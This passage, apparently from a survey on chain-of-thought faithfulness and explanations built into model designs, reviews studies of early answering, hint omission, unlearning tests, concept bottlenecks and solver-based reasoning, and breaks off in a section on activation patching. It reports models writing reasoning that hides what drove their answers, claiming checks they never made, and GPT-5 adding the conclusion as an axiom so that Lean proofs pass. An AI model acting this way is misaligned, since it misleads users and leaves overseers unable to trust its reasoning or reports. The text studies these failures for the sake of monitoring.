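- *Early answering.* They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences made no difference.
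- *Added mistakes.* Another model put an error into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its reasoning.
- *Paraphrase.* Another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader wouldn't notice.
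- *Filler.* They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy is still better than with no reasoning, the extra tokens help by giving the model more computation, whatever they say.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four televisions, and the model must calculate what percentage of the population has at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed "24%" to "20%" in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake affected the answer even though the correct figure was still in the question.

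Filler didn't improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrased reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy as the original. For this model, neither extra computation nor a hidden code seems to explain why reasoning helped. The evidence about filler is weaker than it looks, because the model had probably seen few long rows of dots in training and might have learned to use them if it had seen more.

Results from the other two tests varied widely between tasks. For each task, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same as they left more of the original reasoning in place, then measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means interfering with the reasoning never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on it.

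| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
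| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the two science tasks in the table. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, it made the answers worse.

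The early-answering test may overstate how much the argument itself matters. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps of its reasoning, so cutting those steps removes an answer the model could have copied. The added-mistakes test has less of this problem because the model writes a new ending after the mistake.

Neither test would have detected the bias that Turpin and colleagues found. If a pattern in the examples leads a model to write reasoning that supports (A), and the model then bases its answer on that reasoning, changing the reasoning will change the answer. The model would get a high score even though its reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

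### When the model could answer without reasoning

Lanham and colleagues suspected that the model relied on its reasoning for AQuA and LogiQA because it did badly on those tasks without it. If so, a more capable model should rely on reasoning less. They measured how often models of different sizes gave different answers with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters mostly relied on reasoning less than the 13-billion model, probably because they weren't capable enough to benefit from it.

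Addition allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could control the difficulty. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with two or three digits each. They gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often when they were larger and, at any given size, when the sums were easier. This is good evidence that the answer depends more on the written reasoning when the model can't do the task without it.

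The tasks that require reasoning change as models improve, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to which tasks would require it today. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. Following that advice reduces accuracy, and the advice assumes that reasoning is less faithful when the answer doesn't depend on it.

Reasoning may not need to produce the answer to be faithful. Lanham and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced once the conclusion is already certain, and they say it may still be faithful. For example, a large model could add 264 and 964 internally by the same steps that it writes down. The written steps would then describe the computation accurately, even though the model didn't need to write them to reach the answer.

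There is some evidence that unnecessary and unfaithful reasoning occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong prior belief about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when their belief was weak. Similarly, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of answers that depended on reasoning steps whose meaning didn't support those answers, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.88.

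These findings suggest that a test that only compares answers with and without reasoning may flag the wrong explanations. It will fail a confident model's reasoning when that reasoning is accurate but unnecessary, and it may pass an uncertain model's reasoning even when irrelevant steps influenced the answer.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Adding a bias or editing a model's reasoning creates a situation that users may rarely encounter. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without doing either. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no.

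When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200. Its explanation was that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered "no" 126 times out of 200. The reasoning in one of these responses was that neither place is south of the other in a meaningful sense because they are on different continents.

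The researchers created 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question from each model. To exclude random errors, they counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions were biased towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against this bias.

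Here are some of the results:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before they answer, have the lowest rates. The last figure in the table comes from only two pairs.

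Arcuschin and colleagues think the models were biased towards an answer and then found arguments for it. Different wordings may instead have led a model to recall different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only inconsistency was in the facts, as when a model gave the same film two different release dates. These cases could be failures of memory, though the researchers find the errors suspiciously selective. But in a median of 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and switched its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found that the models' internal activations contained some information about the bias before the reasoning began.

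The test can only detect unfaithful reasoning that comes with mistakes, so the low rates don't show that these models' reasoning is almost always faithful. A pair counts only if the model usually gets one of the questions wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score zero however unfaithful its reasoning was. Accuracy doesn't fully determine the score, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unfaithfulness rate of 0.45%, well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though the two models had broadly similar accuracy.

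Allowing more reasoning didn't always help. Raising the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the rate. With the lower limit, the model had declined to answer some questions because it lacked information. With the higher limit, it invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every positive integer n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single example for n = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it had shown no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid. Reasoning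 models took such unacknowledged shortcuts less often than the ordinary models from the same developers.

These shortcuts are weaker evidence than the contradictory answers. Claude's claim to have examined the constraints carefully was probably false, but it may have in fact jumped from one failed example to the general conclusion. In that case, the text would be a faithful record of bad reasoning, apart from the claim of careful examination. Claude's ability to recognise the error later doesn't show that it was using a better argument at the time.

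### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Suppose a model writes "Copper is a metal" on its way to answering a science question. Deleting the sentence doesn't remove the fact from the model's weights, so the model can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that contextual tests can't show whether written reasoning matches the knowledge a model relies on, and they propose a parametric test instead:

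1. Ask the model a question with and without reasoning, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Train a copy of the model to make one of the sentences less probable, by changing a part of the network that seems to store facts. The training targets only words with substantial content, such as nouns and verbs, so that the model doesn't forget how to write an explanation.
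4. Ask the altered copy for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer has changed, the step counts as faithful.

A chain of thought passes if at least one of its steps does. The model writes no reasoning during this test, so its answer can't depend on written text. The test measures whether the knowledge in the chain of thought contributed to the answer, so it can identify reasoning that was accurate even though the model didn't need to write it. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning on the same questions would show no dependence on it.

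Tutek and colleagues ran the test on four small models and four datasets. Between 22% and 71% of the chains passed, depending on the model and dataset. They also tried adding a mistake to the written reasoning, which changed the answer for 16% to 65% of the chains. Unlearning changed more answers than adding a mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

They interpret their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a faithful step can fail the test if the training doesn't remove the knowledge or if the model can reach the same answer another way. But this holds only if the answers change because the model lost the relevant knowledge, not because the training damaged the model in general.

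When the researchers checked for such damage, the altered models' scores on a general exam had hardly changed, and 95% to 99% of their answers to other questions from the same dataset had stayed the same. Even slight damage could matter, however, because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. Suppose a chain has five steps, all irrelevant to the answer, and unlearning each one has a 4% chance of changing it. If these chances are independent, 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18% of such chains will pass.

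*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or text with shuffled words. Both controls produced substantial faithfulness scores. They also helped explain why scores vary with model size and reasoning length, which would make sense if each extra step is another chance for an accidental change.

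The percentages that Tutek and colleagues report are therefore not safe lower bounds. They also found that answers changed more often when the unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But more effective unlearning may also do more unintended damage, which could explain the correlation too. A better measure would be how much more often the answer changes after unlearning a real step than after unlearning irrelevant text of the same length.

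The test does add evidence that plausibility and faithfulness differ. Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning each step. The same unintended damage may explain some of the mismatch.

### Is reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out a cause?

Researchers have continued to use biased inputs like those of Turpin and colleagues, often by adding a hint that suggests an answer to the question. They select the cases where the model switches to that answer and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues applied this test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They concluded that chains of thought are useful for monitoring models but not sufficient alone, because the reasoning may omit a hint that the model used.

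Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability, and they recommend checking it with causal methods.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to using hints to decide whether reasoning is faithful. A model's computation is spread across many components, so any readable account has to leave some of it out. An account that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

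Zaman and Srivastava began by repeating the hint test with three small models and three kinds of hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favours one answer, another gave the answer in a metadata tag, and the third marked it with black squares. At least 80% of the chains of thought that led to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. For two larger models, the rate was as low as 65% on one dataset. They then made three arguments that these omissions don't prove unfaithfulness.

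**Other tests often give different results from the hint test.** Replacing each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small Llama model. For the same model, at least half of the chains that could be tested by unlearning had a step that passed.

This shows that the tests measure different things, but not that the hint test is wrong. The replacement test shows that an answer depends on its reasoning, which can be true even when the hint determined the content of that reasoning. The unlearning results have the problem Mitsuhashi and colleagues found.

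**Models mention the hint if they get more attempts.** Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint, counting only the responses that gave the hinted answer. If n responses gave that answer and c of them mentioned the hint, then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the questions

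C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For the professor hint, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava think the model can often report the professor's influence but leaves it out of a single short explanation.

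This number is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A user normally reads only one explanation, so they would usually not learn about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also cite the steady rise with k, the number of attempts, as evidence against the model being only occasionally faithful. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as k grows, so we would expect a rise on either view. The difference between kinds of hint is more informative, since it suggests that models mention a person's opinion more readily than a metadata tag, though it doesn't show that the explanations without a mention are accurate.

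**The hint can work through the reasoning.** A hint can push the model towards an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two effects by combining questions and reasoning from different runs:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

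Suppose p, the probability of the hinted answer, is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.50 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so the reasoning matters more than the hint alone.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every dataset, although the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares.

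This is strong evidence that the reasoning influences the answer. But we would expect the same result from the biased reasoning that Turpin describes. The professor's opinion could lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which could then make the professor's answer more likely. The reasoning would help cause the answer, but a reader would still not know why it favoured that answer.

The hint test also has a practical weakness because someone has to decide what counts as a mention. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge and report that it detected mentions with only 36% precision and 31% recall. Their main findings held when they looked only at reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training on one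 test improves results on others, but leaves out hint tests because their results are so sensitive to how mentions are identified.

Whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful depends on what we expect the reasoning to do. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission doesn't prove unfaithfulness if we only require each sentence to be true of the model's process. But it is a failure if we expect the reasoning to let readers predict what the model would do in other cases. The test counts only questions where adding the hint changed the answer, so a reader who trusted the explanation would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

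Barez and colleagues are right that a chain of thought isn't necessary for interpretability, because there are other ways to investigate a model, and that it isn't sufficient, as the evidence from biased inputs shows. It can still be useful, though. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and both groups recommend combining them with causal tests.

The forum essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argues that other explanation methods also have trouble with faithfulness and can express less than chains of thought, and that people leave causes out of their explanations too. The comparison with other methods is fair, since computed highlights and edits can also mislead. It is a good reason not to hold chains of thought to a standard that nothing else meets.

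People's explanations often leave out important causes or misdescribe how they decided. Turpin's post cites this as a reason to expect unfaithful reasoning from models, because models learn from explanations that people wrote. We also know more about what people are likely to leave out than about what models are. A reader may suspect that a colleague deferred to a famous professor, but is unlikely to guess that a model chose (A) because earlier answers were also (A).

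Incompleteness also can't explain all of the evidence. When Gemini answered "no" to both questions about the river and the salt flat, it treated the two hemispheres as decisive in one answer and rejected any comparison between continents in the other, so it applied at least one of its stated rules inconsistently. Mentioning its preference for "no" would have made the explanations more complete, but it would also have shown that the geographical argument wasn't the main reason for its answers.

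Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for confirming that it is sound. If a doctor sees that a model misread a test result in its reasoning, she has good reason to check the diagnosis, even if the model didn't use that step. If she finds no error, she still doesn't know whether something the model left out decided the diagnosis.

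## Is an explanation faithful if the model is built to depend on it?

A chain of thought can omit the real cause of an answer because the model still has access to the question when it answers. Some researchers remove that access by splitting the system in two. The first part produces an explanation, and the second computes the answer from the explanation alone. Lyu and colleagues call this design explain-then-predict.

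If the input can affect the answer only through the explanation, causal faithfulness follows from the design, but explanatory faithfulness doesn't. The explanation usually comes from a neural network that has read the whole input, and the design doesn't show why the network produced that explanation and not another. How much this matters depends on whether the explanation consists of selected words, concept scores or a program.

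### Selecting words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A selector reads the whole review and keeps or drops each word. A predictor sees only the kept words and estimates a star rating. For a high rating of a beer's appearance, the kept words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody showed the selector which words to keep. Training simply minimised this cost:

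cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a point where the text changes from dropped to kept or back, so the last term favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they trained selectors for single aspects such as appearance. In the running example, keeping only "excellent" means one word and two switches, for a penalty of 5λ₁. Keeping "slow" as well raises the penalty to 8λ₁. Training therefore favours dropping "slow" unless keeping it reduces the prediction error by more than 3λ₁, so a word may be missing from the explanation because of the penalty the designer set for keeping words.

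About 96% of the words the model kept to predict appearance came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model. This overlap measures plausibility. The evidence for faithfulness is the model's design, because the predictor receives only the kept words.

Keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, which makes the two networks hard to train together. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that the results varied greatly with the random starting point, and that the selector tended to keep either the whole text or nothing. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

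1. Train a model on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score every word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, which make up 10% to 30% of the text.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the kept words.

The scores in the first step don't need to be faithful to the first model, because the explanation is for the new classifier's prediction. These are the F1 scores for the best version of each method:

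| Task | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews (Movies) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little performance on long texts but much more on SST, where sentences average 17 words and the classifier sees only three or four of them. On whole film reviews, people who read a passage selected by FRESH labelled 92% of the reviews correctly, but people who read a random passage of the same length labelled 84% correctly. Almost any passage is enough to label these reviews, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the selector found the important one.

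Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee only which part of the text the classifier used. FRESH can't show why it selected those words or what the classifier did with them.

### When the selection carries the answer

Suppose the selector keeps "The" whenever it detects a positive review and the last word whenever it detects a negative one. The predictor can learn that "The" means "positive". Its answer would then depend entirely on the explanation, but a reader couldn't learn from "The" why the review was classified as positive. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation. Joint training doesn't discourage it, because a code can lower the prediction error as much as a meaningful phrase can.

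To see whether selections contained such codes, they trained a separate classifier to predict each system's label from the positions of the kept words, without the words themselves. This table shows its accuracy:

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive or negative | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
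| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The positions usually carried some information about the label, and on film reviews they carried much more when the two networks had trained together. Punctuation also carried some information about the label. Counts of commas, capital letters and similar features in the kept text predicted the label of Lei and colleagues' system on IMDB 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts in the full review.

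Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing prevents the predictors from using these signals, not that they did. The pattern could have an innocent cause, such as unhappy reviewers stating their verdict earlier. A more direct test would replace the words with neutral ones in the same positions and check whether the predictor still gave the same label.

A selector can also base its decision on some words and pass different ones to the predictor as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg invent the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also rewards it for choosing words that people would mark as reasons. People rarely mark a country, so it selects "disappointed" instead. The predictor then outputs "negative", although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the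 output positive.

The highlight in this example is sensible and the predictor uses it in the ordinary way, so looking for codes wouldn't reveal the failure. A counterfactual input would reveal it, because it tests the whole system and not only the predictor. FRESH doesn't rule out this failure either. Separate training stops the selector from adapting to the final classifier, but the word scores still come from a model that has read the full review and formed a prediction.

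### Computing the answer from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from scores for ideas that people can name. A version for film reviews might work like this:

1. A designer chooses two concepts, "praises the acting" and "complains about the pace".
2. A network reads the review and gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.8.
3. A formula computes the label from the scores. With weights of +4 and −1.75, the total is 4 × 0.9 − 1.75 × 0.8 = 2.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.90 for "positive".

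A reader can check this arithmetic and change the scores. If the praise was sarcastic, the reader can set the first score to 0, which lowers the probability to 0.20. The design guarantees that the label follows from the scores, but not that the first score measures praise for the acting. It also doesn't show which words produced the 0.9.

Researchers first used concept bottlenecks mainly to classify images, and several groups have since adapted them to language. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as the concepts for recognising hate speech and replies to it, because a language model can judge how well an adjective fits a text and a person can check that judgement. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts a layer of named concepts into an existing language model, and a user can change the concepts' values while the model runs. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes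 a system that learns its own concept dimensions at several layers instead of starting from a list. Someone then has to work out what each dimension means, so the names are also explanations and could be wrong.

The largest attempt at a concept bottleneck is Steerling, a language model with over a hundred thousand concepts, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). More concepts make the bottleneck less likely to discard information the task requires. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this loss as the usual reason concept bottlenecks are less accurate than ordinary models. But a larger set of concepts restricts the model less. Even seventeen yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, enough to give every review in a collection of 100,000 its own code.

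### Extra information in the scores

A concept score can be accurate and still tell the predictor more than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose four kinds of review are equally common, and a network scores them for "praises the acting" as follows:

| Review | Does it praise the acting? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 0.91 |
| Negative | Yes | 0.89 |
| Positive | No | 0.11 |
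| Negative | No | 0.09 |

A reader who sees 0.91 will correctly conclude that the review praises the acting. But praise for the acting is equally common in positive and negative reviews here, so it says nothing about the label, while the second decimal place gives the label away completely. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

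where Y is the correct label, C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the table, I(C; Y) is 0 bits and I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit.

How the two parts are trained affects the risk. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three methods. In joint training, both parts learn at once, so the network can adjust its scores to suit the predictor. In sequential training, the predictor learns from the finished network's scores and can still pick up information hidden in them. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true values, which are 0 or 1, so it never learns to use the second decimal place. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would also remove the leak in the table.

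*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same principle to free text. One model writes a caption for an image, and a separately trained classifier labels the image from the caption alone. The classifier can't influence how the first model writes, which removes one reason the captions might turn into a private code.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores for the average amount of leakage, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports them for four designs trained on images. The score for extra information about the label was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers to recover some of the lost accuracy. A probabilistic version scored 0.108. These figures come from a single training run, so the order of the last two could easily change.

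The fourth design had the best leakage score, only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores don't have to carry any extra information. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the answer depends on the concepts.

Other designs give the predictor both the concept scores and an unrestricted representation of the input. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, restricting such a predictor to the concepts can make it substantially less accurate. When such a model is as accurate as an ordinary one, it is worth checking how much of its accuracy remains without the unrestricted representation.

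### Running the explanation as a program

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a design called Faithful CoT for questions that a computer can solve once somebody has formalised them. A language model translates the question into a symbolic form, such as a program, and a deterministic solver runs it. Take the question "A cinema sells 40 tickets at $9 each and pays $150 to rent the film. How much is left?" The model might write:

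```
# How much did the cinema take?
income = 40 * 9
# How much is left after the rent?
left = income - 150
```

The interpreter calculates 360, then 210, and returns 210 as the answer. With ordinary reasoning, the model could write the same two lines and then answer 200. Here it can't, because the interpreter produces the answer from the code alone, without access to the question. The guarantee covers only the two lines of code. The interpreter skips comments, so the English questions written there could be misleading without affecting the answer.

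If the model wrongly writes "income + 150", the answer becomes 510, and the program shows where the mistake came from, so it is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, makes the guarantee conditional on a correct translation of the problem. The translation must be correct for the answer to be trusted, but the answer follows from the program either way. Papers on such systems often call an accurate translation "faithful", which is different from an explanation being faithful.

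*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reported that the design also improved performance, but a recent study of contracts found that a solver often made the answers less accurate. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models whether a statement follows from a contract clause, contradicts it or does neither. They used 610 examples, labelled by strict logic, and compared three methods:

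| Model | Direct answer | Model translates, then states the result | Model translates, then a solver runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Compared with direct answers, the solver raised accuracy only for Claude, by 11.4 points, and lowered it for the other models by 5.7 to 23.1 points. Some of the loss came from faulty code. Wrong labels account for only about 31 of DeepSeek's 55 points of error with the solver, so many of its programs probably produced no label.

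For every model, the middle method was more accurate than the solver. The middle method prompted the model to classify by running the solver, but gave it only its own text to work with. The model often gave a result that its formulas didn't support, which Wang and colleagues call scope laundering. The written logic looks the same in both methods, but in the middle one it is an ordinary chain of thought, and the model's answer doesn't have to follow from it.

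Many of the disagreements concerned unstated assumptions. For example, one clause covers all information, however someone discloses or records it. Most readers would agree that confidential information may therefore include things said aloud, but a solver returns "neither" unless it is given an explicit premise that speech is a form of disclosure. If the model adds the premise, a lawyer can at least find it in the program and dispute it.

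### A program written to reach its answer

A solver can't detect whether a program expresses the question or only produces an answer that the model already favoured. In the cinema example, it would accept the single line "left = 210" or a pointless calculation that happened to come to 210.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this behaviour on 303 logic problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate each problem's premises into axioms in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then prove the conclusion true or false. Lean accepts any axioms the model writes, including ones that aren't in the problem.

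The researchers first asked the models for the translation and the proof together. In some conditions, they told the model to prove that a conclusion was true, and separately that it was false. If the premises are consistent, an accurate translation should allow at most one of these proofs. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. On the larger of the two sets, with about 200 problems, both proofs succeeded for at most four problems in any condition, excluding faulty problems.

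The results changed when the model had to finalize its translation first and prove the conclusion in a second step. GPT-5 added axioms in the second step in 107 of 909 runs, although it was told not to change the translation. Of the 105 additions that the researchers classified, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom, which is the logical equivalent of "left = 210". On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with additions took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), so it seems to have added axioms after attempts without them had failed.

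Comparing the two steps exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they were already in the translation. One problem had a premise about where someone had won something and a conclusion about the event at which they had won it. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning had included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof was valid, but the axioms gave no independent support for the answer.

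GPT-5 translated the same premise accurately but couldn't prove the conclusion, and then added the conclusion as an axiom. The proof then succeeded, but GPT-5 still reported "uncertain", so its final answer didn't follow from the proof. A system keeps the guarantee only if it takes the answer directly from the solver.

Newer models may mistranslate less often, at least in mathematics. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests translations of problems that have a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers from the same translation, the translation must be wrong. This check flagged 1.8% of 626 problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rate of mistranslation could be higher, because a translation would pass if only one answer could be proved from it and that answer was wrong.

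### Rudin's case and the demand for tests

Rudin argued in 2018 that people should use inherently interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is in effect a second, simpler model, and it must differ from the original somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the original. People can follow an interpretable model directly, so they don't need a second model that could be wrong.

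Jacovi and Goldberg argued in their paper on defining faithfulness that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it, and that researchers should test such models the same way they test post-hoc methods. Their example was attention, which many researchers had treated as a built-in explanation before experiments cast doubt on it.

Rudin's argument is strongest for a model that is simple throughout, such as a short list of rules. The designs in this section are simple only in the second half, and sometimes not even there, since FRESH's final classifier is a large network. The opaque part has moved to the selector, the concept scorer or the translator. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand seems right for these systems, although one part of the claim needs little testing, because anyone can inspect the design and confirm that the predictor receives nothing but the explanation.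 Only experiments can show whether the explanation means what a reader takes it to mean.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg made this second requirement explicit. They call an explanation aligned if the system behaves as people would naturally infer from it. They mention networks built from modules named for their jobs. Other researchers had found that some of these modules did something different. The diagram of the modules exactly recorded the computation, but the names misled readers about it.

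They also proposed a different order for highlights, called predict-select-verify. The model first predicts from the full text, a selector then picks words as evidence for that prediction, and the system checks that the words support it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the answer comes from the full text, but it loses the guarantee that the answer depends only on the selected words. A reader who sees "excellent" highlighted can conclude only that the word is enough to support the label, not that the model ignored "film".

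## Can an explanation be read from the model's internal computation, or checked against it?

If the word "film" helped to produce the label "positive", something inside the network must have responded to "film" and passed its influence on to the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such pathways. They can present a pathway as an explanation itself, or compare it with a reason the model wrote.

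### Finding a circuit

Most current language models are transformers, whose main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, an early model, with about 32,000 connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of this network of components and connections, and researchers claim that each circuit carries out a particular behaviour.

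In the most studied example, GPT-2 completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To find the components responsible, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its logit difference, which is its raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
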